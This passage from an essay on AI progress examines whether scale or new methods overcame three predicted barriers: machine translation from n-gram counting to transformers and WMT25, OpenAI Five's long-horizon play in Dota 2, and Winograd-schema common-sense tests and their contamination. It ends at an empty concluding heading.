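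These models worked by counting short sequences of words. To estimate how likely "park" is after "box was in the", a model divides the number of times "box was in the park" appears in the training text by the number of times "box was in the" appears. Any sequence missing from the training text gets a probability of zero, however sensible it is. The standard remedy, Kneser-Ney smoothing, moves a little probability from the sequences that did occur to those that didn't. A word gets a larger share if it follows many different words. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so it gets a small share after other words.

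Brants and colleagues introduced a cruder remedy, which they called stupid backoff. If the full sequence appears in the training data, the program uses its relative frequency. Otherwise it drops the first word, scores the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a constant, usually 0.4.

Suppose the program is translating "La boîte était dans le parc", where "parc" can mean a park or a playpen. With invented counts:

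- "box was in the" occurs 10,000 times and "box was in the park" twice, so "park" scores 2 / 10,000 = 0.0002.
- "box was in the playpen" never occurs, so the program drops "box". "Was in the" occurs 5,000,000 times and "was in the playpen" 250 times, so "playpen" scores 0.4 × 250 / 5,000,000 = 0.00002.

"Park" gets ten times the score. If the shorter sequence had been missing as well, the program would have dropped another word and multiplied by 0.4 again.

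Stupid backoff's scores for all possible next words don't add up to one, so they are not real probabilities. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explained that this lets the program compute each score directly from the counts and spread the work over many machines. As the training text grew, the quality of stupid backoff approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing. This makes sense, because with more text a program finds the full sequence more often, so what it does with missing sequences matters less.

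### From counting to attention

In the park example, the story may have been about a toddler's toys two sentences earlier, but a model that counts five-word sequences uses only the four preceding words. Counting longer sequences is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ five-word sequences, and two trillion tokens contain at most one in five trillion of them. Most of the others are nonsense, but many are ordinary English, and each additional word of context multiplies the possibilities by 100,000. A counting model also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so it would learn nothing about boxes from a thousand sentences about crates in playpens.

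Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts, so what a network learns about crates partly carries over to boxes. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le built a translator from two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running list of numbers as their memory. The first network turned the source sentence into a single list, and the second produced the translation from it. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. On a standard English-to-French test, five such models together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a conventional statistical system and 37.0 for the best conventional system.

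Squeezing a long sentence into one list loses detail. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio addressed this in the same year by keeping a separate list for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, their network calculated how relevant every source word was and took a weighted average of the lists, a method they called attention. It raised their network's BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 with the same training data. Nine times as much text would have been a poor substitute for attention while the network still had to pass everything through one list.

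The transformer followed in 2017. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. From each word's list of numbers, a transformer computes three new ones, known as the query q, the key k and the value v. The weight that word i gives to word j is

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum runs over all the words m. The new list for word i is the average of all the values, using these weights. In Bar-Hillel's story, the numbers for "pen" can take in information from "toy" and "box" in one step, however far away those words are. A transformer can also process all the words of a training sentence at the same time, which suits graphics cards well.

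Vaswani's team estimated the training compute of their models and of earlier ones, which gives an unusually clear comparison between a new idea and more scale. On English to German the results were:

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network with attention (2016) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier result, several convolutional networks combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
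| Transformer, small version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer used the same compute as Google's recurrent network and scored 3.8 points higher. The small transformer beat both earlier systems with a seventh of the recurrent network's compute. Scale still helped, since the large transformer used seven times as much compute as the small one and scored 1.1 points higher.

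### The 2025 evaluations

The transformer soon spread far beyond translation, and general-purpose language models built on it now translate better than specialized translation systems. The main evidence comes from an annual comparison run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They used recent texts to reduce the chance that a system had seen them in training, picked difficult ones where they had enough material, and supplied whole documents instead of single sentences.

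Professional annotators judged the results for 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, won in 14 of them. The human translations reached the top group in only six, so in the other nine the annotators rated at least one machine above the human translator. Better translators might have won more often. The comparison is still close to the test Bar-Hillel set, because he compared machines with the average qualified translator and accepted that translators make mistakes.

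Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic measures in all but one language pair, but human annotators ranked it considerably below the best system. BLEU is also an automatic measure, so the gains of 2014 to 2017 should be treated with similar caution, although differences as large as nine points are unlikely to be an artefact of the measure.

Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, notes in the commentary *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the large language models on every task. General training seems to add something that training on translations lacks. Knowledge of the world is an obvious candidate, but the models also differ in size and data, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the scores.

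Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems still struggle with non-standard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages. WMT (2025), announcing a separate task on terminology, described general translation as nearly human in quality, at least for languages with plenty of text, but specialised scientific, financial and legal translation as "far from being solved". Bar-Hillel had also worried about specialised translation, because a program translating a Russian chemistry paper will use a word's usual English equivalent even in the rare case where it is wrong, and the result will look perfectly reasonable.

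The 2025 comparison also included Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and Maasai, as spoken in Kenya. The description "nearly human" was not meant for languages like these. A model can learn the size of a playpen from English and use that knowledge in any language, but it can learn how to say "playpen" in Maasai only from Maasai text. Such languages have too few examples, and more computation can't fully make up for that.

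### Bar-Hillel's sentence today

A large language model of 2026 will most likely interpret "pen" in "The box was in the pen" as a playpen, at least if the prompt includes the whole story. This would refute the claim that no imaginable program could do so, but it would be weak evidence of anything more. The sentence has been famous for over sixty years, so the training text almost certainly contains it along with explanations of the answer, and the model could have memorised the solution.

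New sentences would make a better test. One could put a ladder, a lamb or a spare ink cartridge in the pen and check whether the translation of "pen" changes with the size of the object. Bar-Hillel supplied the useful pair "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". Both contain the same words, so a program that relies only on which words occur together must treat "pen" the same way in both and get one of them wrong. Later researchers built test collections on a similar principle, using pronouns instead of ambiguous nouns.

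Even a perfect score on such pairs would not show how a model gets the answer. It might compare sizes, or it might have learned enough about which things people describe as being inside others. For translation, the difference matters only if the second method fails on unusual sentences, because Bar-Hillel's claim was about the quality of the output. He brought in the encyclopedia only because he thought that quality required it.

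### The verdict

A new method that scales overcame this barrier. Systems based on word counts improved greatly with more text, which often helped more than a cleverer algorithm. But even with two trillion tokens, they could not use distant context or apply what they learned about one word to another. Neural networks with attention could do both. The transformer's contribution is harder to classify, since it may mostly have reduced the compute needed, as Branwen thought.

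Bar-Hillel was right that enlarging the translation programs of 1960 would not make them translate well, and that a successful machine would have to learn. He was probably also right that good translation needs knowledge of the world. But he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. Much of it was already in text people had written for each other, and a network trained to predict that text learned enough of it to translate well.

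His warning about smooth output has held up better than his prediction. The systems he knew often produced text so clumsy that readers could tell something was wrong. Modern systems' mistakes are usually fluent, and readers who don't know the original language can't easily spot them.

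## Long-term planning in the game Dota 2

Unlike Papert and Bar-Hillel, the people who doubted the Dota 2 program were building it themselves, and they later wrote that they had been wrong. In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that most people in reinforcement learning, including its own staff, had thought such long games would take "fundamentally new advances", such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. Ten months later, after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, OpenAI said it had chosen Dota 2 because the game seemed out of reach of existing methods. It concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

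Irpan (2018), a reinforcement-learning researcher outside the company, wrote after the first wins against amateurs that he too had expected the long horizon to require more than the standard algorithm. He had attributed AI progress about equally to hardware and software, and now revised the split to 60–40 in favour of hardware.

### Why a long game looked hard

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The project's full technical report, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), states that OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game. By comparison, a game of chess usually lasts 80 moves and a game of Go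 150.

If the only reward is for winning, a program that learns from rewards has to work out which of some 100,000 decisions by five heroes deserve the credit. A team may make a good decision in the fifth minute, then hundreds of bad ones, and lose. Over many games, the good decision will lead to victory slightly more often than the alternatives, but later events obscure the difference, and the program needs more games to detect it when each game is longer.

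Hierarchical reinforcement learning was meant to shorten the planning horizon. In its usual form, a controller picks a behaviour lasting many steps, called an option, such as "attack the nearest tower", and a lower-level policy carries it out. If each option lasts 100 steps, the controller makes 200 decisions in a game of 20,000 steps, not many more than a Go player makes. The lower-level policy gets short tasks, each with its own reward.

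Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, give the example of travelling from New York to Paris. Someone who tried to get closer to Paris with every movement would end up stuck in the easternmost corner of a room. The best route might start with a subway ride away from Paris, which is easy to choose as part of a decision to "go to the airport" but hard to discover one muscle movement at a time.

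But someone has to supply the options or find a way to learn them. Irpan joked that everyone in reinforcement learning eventually decides the field must solve hierarchy, then discovers how hard that is. He wrote that the alternative was to "just throw more GPUs at it".

### The algorithm

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 with no hierarchy. A neural network receives about 16,000 numbers describing what the team can see and assigns a probability to each possible action. It also estimates V, the total future reward from the current position. Suppose an action earns a reward r and changes the position from s to s′. In the simplest version, the program then calculates

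A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number slightly below one. If A is positive, the action turned out better than the network had estimated, and training makes it more likely. If A is negative, training makes it less likely. PPO also removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20% in one round, so a few lucky games can't distort the policy too much.

The value estimate V carries credit back through the game. During training, positions just before a victory get a high V first, then positions that tend to lead to those, and so on back to the start. An action in the tenth minute can then earn credit within seconds if it raises V. OpenAI Five learned from segments of only 34 seconds, with V standing in for the rest of the game. A flat algorithm can therefore handle a long horizon in principle. It was unclear whether its estimates would ever be accurate enough,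 but larger batches of games make them more accurate by averaging out luck.

Each hero had its own copy of the network, with the same parameters but a separate memory. The memory was an LSTM, a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed in the 1990s to deal with vanishing gradients. The final network had 159 million parameters. It learned by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones so that it could still beat strategies it had stopped using.

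### How far ahead the program looked

γ is the discount factor. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ times its full value, so it loses half its weight when γⁿ = ½, which gives

n = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

For γ = 0.998, −ln γ is 0.002002, so n = 0.6931 / 0.002002 ≈ 346 steps, or 46 seconds at 7.5 steps a second. For γ = 0.9997, −ln γ is 0.00030005, so n ≈ 2,310 steps, or just over five minutes.

| γ | Half-life of a reward | Weight of a reward ten minutes away |
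|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 0.01% |
| 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 26% |
| 0.99996 | 39 minutes | 84% |

A low γ makes learning easier, because fewer later events add noise, but the program then ignores distant consequences. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during its mid-2018 training run. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second, whereas the settings that Berner and colleagues list for the end of the project imply nearly ten minutes.

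They also tested whether the longer horizon helped by continuing to train a skilled version of the program with several different values of γ. The further ahead the program looked, the more often it beat the version it had started from, though the gains shrank at the longest horizons. This is the most direct evidence that plain PPO could learn from consequences several minutes away, though a game lasts much longer than that. Gwern Branwen, who in 2018 listed hierarchy among the many things OpenAI Five did without, called its time horizons "absurdly short".

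### Eight times more training

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two games to professionals at the Dota 2 world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) said the program had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, and that it needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its last hand-written rules. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

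OpenAI attributed the change to eight times more training compute. The program had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself, up from about 10,000, and it won 99.9% of its games against the August 2018 version. Training had used 800 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² operations, a little under a quarter of what GPT-3 took a year later. That figure covers only updating the network, and playing the games took about twice as much again.

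OpenAI changed more than the amount of compute. Three days after the second defeat, it doubled the size of the LSTM, which more than tripled the number of parameters. Over the following months, it gave the network new inputs and actions. Berner and colleagues then trained a new network, called Rerun, using the final code throughout. Training took 150 petaflop/s-days, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions.

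If 800 petaflop/s-days was eight times the 2018 total, the 2018 version had used about 100. That version lost to professionals, while Rerun played above champion level with only one and a half times as much compute. Much of the eightfold increase seems to have gone on training with worse settings and adapting to changes. Rerun still used plain PPO, so it is evidence against the need for hierarchy, but also against the idea that the improvement came from compute alone.

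OpenAI could train one network for ten months only because it had tools, which it called surgery, for carrying the network across changes. When it added a new input, for example, it set that input's weights to zero, so the network played exactly as before until it learned to use the information. OpenAI performed surgery over twenty times. Berner and colleagues calculated that starting again each time would have taken 40 months. But the patched network levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun.

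### Shaped rewards and other help

OpenAI Five received rewards throughout a 45-minute game, not only at the end. Winning earned 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, and each unit of gold earned 0.006, while a hero's death subtracted 1. Team members who knew the game had chosen these values at the start. Most of the rewards come soon after the actions that earn them, so they break a long game into short tasks. Hierarchy was supposed to do much of that. The reliance on these rewards weakens the result more than any of the other limits.

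In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded the program only for winning or losing and set γ to 0.99996. The program learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155. A hand-written program that could beat beginners rated about 100, and the version that beat the champions rated 254. On this scale, a player rated about 8 points above an opponent wins 80% of games. Plain PPO can therefore learn something useful from a single reward per game, but nobody has shown that it could reach a professional level that way.

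OpenAI also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes. Before a match, the teams take turns choosing heroes, and a bad selection can decide the result. OpenAI (2018) reported that its program lost a game after the audience deliberately picked awkward heroes for it. Seventeen heroes allow only 4.9 million pairs of teams, so the program could evaluate every one in advance. Irpan (2019) pointed out that this is impossible with the full set. The 117 heroes allow some 22 quadrillion pairs.

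The evidence is mixed on whether more training would have covered more heroes. In a small test, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the system's play with the new ones reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the final.

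Hand-written rules also decided which items each hero bought and in what order. After its defeats, OpenAI wanted to remove such rules, but it later won with them still in place. These rules matter here because deciding what to save for is a form of long-term planning.

### The public games

For four days in April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted 3,140 of these as wins because the opponents abandoned them, some before play began. OpenAI Five won 99% of the remaining games.

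Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that a single team was responsible for ten of OpenAI Five's 42 defeats. According to ONE Esports, that team won its ten games in a row by split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack buildings in different places instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on big fights. Its opponents in self-play presumably did too, which would have given it little practice against a team that avoided them.

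### Rare rewards and fixed datasets

OpenAI warned in 2019 that its method needed so much experience that collecting it outside a game or simulator can be impractical.

NetHack is a dungeon game in which a successful human run takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. Henaff and colleagues observed that researchers had trained flat programs on billions of examples but hierarchical ones typically on only millions, partly because the latter are hard to run in parallel. They built a hierarchical system at least 35 times faster than earlier ones and trained it on 30 billion steps, after which it clearly beat flat programs. Hierarchy had been thought to be the missing new idea, but earlier hierarchical programs had apparently also lacked scale.

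But the advantage may have little to do with long-term planning. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) built an improved version that also beat PPO. Its controller mixes several hand-written rewards, such as those for eating or finding better armour. Changing how far ahead the controller looked hardly affected the results. They concluded that hierarchy helped by making the program try more varied behaviour. For example, plain PPO mostly kept descending and missed a side branch near the top of the dungeon in over half its games, while the hierarchical program learned to go back up.

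In the same experiments, PPO improved as γ rose to 0.9995 but collapsed at higher values, probably because the estimates became too noisy. OpenAI Five trained successfully with γ above 0.9995, but it also trained on far more experience. Its 45,000 years of play at 7.5 steps a second come to about 10¹³ steps, over a thousand times the 8 billion in this NetHack test. The collapse therefore doesn't show that PPO would fail on NetHack at OpenAI's scale, and nobody seems to have tried. Neither approach has solved NetHack.

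The case for scale is weakest where there is no simulator and a program must learn from a fixed set of recordings. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that many standard methods barely improved with more data on long, complex tasks, even with datasets on the scale of a billion examples. Shortening the horizon helped, but *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a program learns only from short stretches of recorded play, the best policy and a worse one can look identical, even with unlimited data.

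### The verdict

This barrier fell to scale with adjustments. OpenAI had expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning but beat the world champions without it, using an existing algorithm and an old type of network. The main adjustment was the shaped rewards, which made the horizon shorter than the length of a game suggests. Better code and settings also produced some of the gains that OpenAI first credited to compute.

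The Dota 2 result refuted the claim that a game this long requires hierarchical methods even when the simulator is fast and rewards are frequent. Researchers who expected long horizons to remain hard without those two conditions have so far been right. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that non-hierarchical methods are still the usual choice in 2026, but a robot or a company can't get the 45,000 years of practice that the Dota 2 system had.

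## Common-sense questions and the Winograd schemas

The Dota 2 program could practise in a simulator, but no simulator covers most everyday knowledge, such as which objects fit inside others or why someone might be ungrateful. Many researchers expected that people would have to write this common sense down for machines in a formal language. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a short reading test that they thought no program could pass without such knowledge. Eight years later language models came close to human scores on it, and two of its three designers then argued that the test had not measured common sense.

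### One changed word

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, where the change reverses the meaning of a pronoun. Terry Winograd published the original pair in 1972, and this is the best-known one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The test presents one of the two sentences, chosen at random, and asks what is too big or too small.

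A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always picking the first noun, must get one of the two sentences wrong, as with Bar-Hillel's pen and inkstand, so it averages 50%, no better than guessing.

A program might still exploit the changed word. "Fast" often appears near "racecar", which would give away the answer in a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast. The designers therefore replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They also excluded questions that only one of the nouns could sensibly answer, such as whether the women or the pills were pregnant. They argued that a large collection of text would probably not help much with the remaining schemas, because words like "given" and "received" appear in similar contexts but lead to opposite answers. They called such questions "Google-proof", as long as nobody had posted the answers on the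 web.

Levesque and his co-authors believed that a system would need common-sense knowledge about space, time, physical reasoning, emotions, social constructs and many other domains to pass the test. They thought the most likely way to build one was to represent that knowledge explicitly and give a program procedures for reasoning with it. Statistical methods had succeeded on limited tasks, but they thought these methods generally did not extend to reasoning this deep. They offered this as a prediction and did not claim that a statistical approach was impossible. If statistics over large collections of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it".

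### The scores from 2016 to 2020

The only contest took place in 2016. Its first round used 60 pronoun questions, mostly without the paired sentences. According to the contest's web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best score was 58%, so the organisers awarded no prize and held no second round. Most entrants had built into their programs the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, which was useless on new ones.

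*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a later reasoning program that took the knowledge-based approach. It solved 84.2% of the schemas when people translated the sentences into its formal language and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When another program did the translating, the reasoning program solved fewer than half. The reasoning worked, but the approach got stuck because nobody had a good way to give the program the knowledge it needed, which is roughly the problem Bar-Hillel had raised with his example of the box in the pen.

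Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, avoided the problem. They replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and asked a language model which version was more probable. Their better method scored only the words after the replacement. For the trophy it compared

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

with the same probability after "because the suitcase". Scoring the whole sentence would also reward a noun simply for being more expected at that point, before the model has reached the word that decides the answer.

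The later models in this table, except those with extra training, used much the same idea. All scores are for the standard collection of 273 sentences.

| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Neural network with knowledge bases | 52.8% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 recurrent language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
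| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |

People scored about 92% in a 2015 test on 143 of the schemas. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better Language Models*, stresses that the model had no training on the task. GPT-3 had none either.

Some critics rejected the approach from the start. Walid S. (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, claimed to find three serious flaws in Trinh and Le's paper and argued that data-driven methods could not be serious models of the reasoning that language requires. Trinh and Le's score of 63.7% made this argument plausible. They had also picked some of their training text for its similarity to the test questions, though without using the answers. One model trained on that text scored 62.6%, slightly more than a combination of ten models trained on other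 text.

### Size and pretraining

Comparing models within one family isolates the effect of size better than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, but it was also trained on more and different text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, also reports results for smaller versions trained on the same number of tokens. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, scored 66.3% on the Winograd schemas, 22 points below the largest. Llama 2, a later family from Meta, shows the same trend on WinoGrande, a harder set of questions. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.2% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 80.2%.

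Pretraining on unlabelled text was the new method. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored 13 points higher than the 2017 system that relied on knowledge bases, although some of that gain must come from training on far more text. The transformer by itself contributed little at first. One that Trinh and Le trained on Wikipedia scored 54.1%, in the same range as their recurrent networks. Roughly, pretraining raised small models from near chance to about two thirds of the questions correct, and increasing their size closed most of the remaining gap to human scores.

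RoBERTa had about 355 million parameters, some 500 times fewer than GPT-3, and reached 90.1% after extra training on tens of thousands of similar questions. The extra training was an efficient way to get a high score, but it made the result a poor test of the original claim, because the test's designers had wanted to examine programs that already understood pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues write that there is "no point" in training a system on Winograd schemas specifically. GPT-3's slightly lower score is therefore more impressive.

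### Contamination and word associations

Levesque's proviso about answers on the web soon failed. NYU hosts a public collection that prints the correct answers directly under the schemas. If a model has seen a question with its answer during training, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect only memorization.

OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for passages that overlapped with the Winograd test. It flagged 45% of the questions, and GPT-3's score on the rest was 2.6% lower. OpenAI marked the result with an asterisk. That drop is too small to explain a rise from near chance to 88%.

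In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) also looked for looser overlaps. For a question about a man who couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy, they searched for any training sentence where "couldn't lift" came shortly before "was so heavy". BERT answered 79.2% of the 53 questions with such a match correctly, and 69.5% of the other 220. RoBERTa scored 91.7% with a match and 85.7% without, but only 21 questions had no match in its training data, so the gap is about one question.

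Exact copies of a question did not help at all. Emami and colleagues explain that a copy is just as ambiguous as the original, whereas in "Tom couldn't lift Melissa because she was so heavy" the pronoun's gender reveals the answer. This explanation applies only to copies without answers. The version of RoBERTa in this experiment had extra training on a set of labelled questions that, as Kocijan and colleagues note, shares many sentences with the 273 questions, so its overall score of 91.2% is suspect. The 90.1% in the table came from training on a different set.

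Word associations were a real but limited flaw in the test. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and "it" has to be repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 sentences like this among the 273 and showed that Trinh and Le's improvement came mostly from them. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only 57%. GPT-3 must have answered at least 86% of the other questions correctly.

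Subtler patterns might still have been giving answers away. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, collected 44,000 new questions from paid online workers and built a filter to find such patterns. It worked in four steps:

1. RoBERTa turned each question into a list of numbers.
2. The program trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, to predict whether the answer was the first or the second option.
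3. It removed up to 500 questions whose answers the classifiers predicted correctly at least 75% of the time.
4. It repeated the process until few such questions remained.

One of the rejected questions was about a monkey who loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting. A program can answer it by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved, without knowing anything about monkeys. About 12,000 questions survived the filter. People answered 94% of them correctly, and the best model 79.1%.

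Part of that gap was an artefact, because Sakaguchi's group had used RoBERTa to choose the questions and then tested RoBERTa on them. Even so, a larger fine-tuned model had reached 91.3% by 2021. Kocijan and colleagues also found many poor questions in the filtered set, including one in which a square tablecloth doesn't cover a round table and the program must say which was square.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a stricter scoring method that counts a pair of sentences as correct only if the model gets both right. Guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%. With this and other changes, existing models scored much lower. The analysis concentrated on models with extra training, so it provides little evidence about GPT-3.

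### Why the designers changed their minds

The retrospective by Kocijan and colleagues is unusual because its authors include Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to design the test, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models. They accept that models had largely overcome the challenge, and they say it was a mistake to assume that choosing the right noun requires common-sense knowledge and reasoning, since a machine may not do it that way even if people do.

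The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in February 2011. He predicted that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" for one narrow kind of ambiguity and produce no progress on the problem of understanding.

They mainly argue that answering a schema correctly doesn't show that a model can use the same knowledge in other tasks. Someone who knows that an object too big for one container won't fit into a smaller one can use this to interpret a sentence, follow a story about packing, plan how to load a van or program a robot to do it. A model that answers the trophy question correctly has shown only that it can interpret the sentence. The questions also cover a narrow range of common-sense knowledge. Only one schema in the collection involves reasoning about what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any involve practical crafts such as knitting.

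The retrospective also cites tests that asked models to choose both an answer and the right explanation for it. Models that chose the right noun often chose the wrong reason. This is better evidence than the general argument, because it suggests that the models reached the answer some other way. But it comes from models of about 2020, and a system might use a fact correctly without being able to recognise a good explanation of it. The retrospective shows that a model can score highly without common sense, but not that these models had none.

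### Lists of questions that models got wrong

Critics who distrusted benchmarks often published individual questions instead. In August 2020 Marcus and Davis described experiments on GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one story, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. In GPT-3's continuation, you drink it and die. In another story, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Of 157 questions, Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had picked the questions to probe for weaknesses, so these counts don't estimate how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

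GPT-3's defenders replied that it was built to continue text, not to give advice. A story that dwells on a drink somebody can't smell does sound like the beginning of a poisoning. Rewording a prompt or sampling several continuations often produced a sensible answer. Marcus and Davis cared more about reliability, and a system that says juice is harmless only when the prompt is worded the right way is unreliable. Both sides have a point, but the defenders were measuring what GPT-3 could do at its best, while the critics were measuring what it did on the first attempt.

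Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more fundamental objection the same year. They imagined two people on separate islands who talk through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It manages small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

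The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. The meaning of a message is the link between its words and something outside language, such as an object or what the speaker intends.
2. A system trained only on text sees the words and never the other side of that link.
3. It therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question and got nonsense. GPT-3 did much better when Gwern Branwen tried it, and current models give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while a language model is trained on millions of people's accounts of bears, sticks and weapons. So the story fails as a prediction about what models will say. This doesn't refute the argument, because Bender and Koller can reply that good advice without a link to the world is still only form. But if no answer could count against the third step,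 it is a view about the word "meaning" and doesn't predict any failure.

Yann LeCun made a claim that is easier to test in an interview with Lex Fridman in January 2022. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves with the table. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

### How later models answered

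In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 several of the questions that the original had got wrong, and it answered most of them well. Models soon handled LeCun's table example too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 reasoned about such situations with ease. GPT-4 could also process images, so its success doesn't strictly show what a model can learn from text, but models trained only on text have since answered this kind of question. LeCun was probably right that hardly anybody had written the fact down, but people do write about bumped tables and spilled coffee, and a model can work out the rule from those descriptions.

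Marcus replied to Alexander that correct answers to particular published sentences prove little, since it was still easy to find new errors of the same sort.

He had a good reason to discount them. As with Bar-Hillel's sentence, later models may have trained on the published question together with an explanation of the right answer, which can make a correct answer much weaker evidence of ability. Suppose a model with the ability answers correctly 95% of the time and a model without it 30% of the time. A correct answer to a fresh question then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3. If the question has circulated and the model without the ability has a 90% chance of repeating the published answer, the factor is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

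Contamination is a bigger problem for a single question than for the Winograd collection, where researchers could compare questions that overlapped with the training data with questions that didn't. The remedy is again to write variants, such as one where the object sits on a tablecloth that someone whips away, or one where a lamp hangs above the table. Failures on a published question are still informative, because contamination can only make the question easier.

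The critics' lists were also weak evidence about what the next model could do. Within three years, larger models could answer nearly all the individual questions that Marcus, Davis and LeCun had made famous.

### Tests from 2025

*WinoWhat* reworded every question in the public WinoGrande validation set while keeping its meaning. All the models in the study did worse on the reworded questions. Memorisation seemed to explain little of this, because the models did hardly any better on questions that appeared in the training text. The models apparently depended on the wording in some other way, though a paraphrase can also make a sentence harder to read. *WinoWhat* cites scores of 87.5% for GPT-4 and 94% for people on the original questions.

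SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, keeps most of its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. A small group of people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model of autumn 2024, got 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% about a year later. The questions surround a simple fact with distracting details, so they test attention as well as common sense. The rapid rise is still hard to explain if models had only learned the answers to old questions.

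### The verdict

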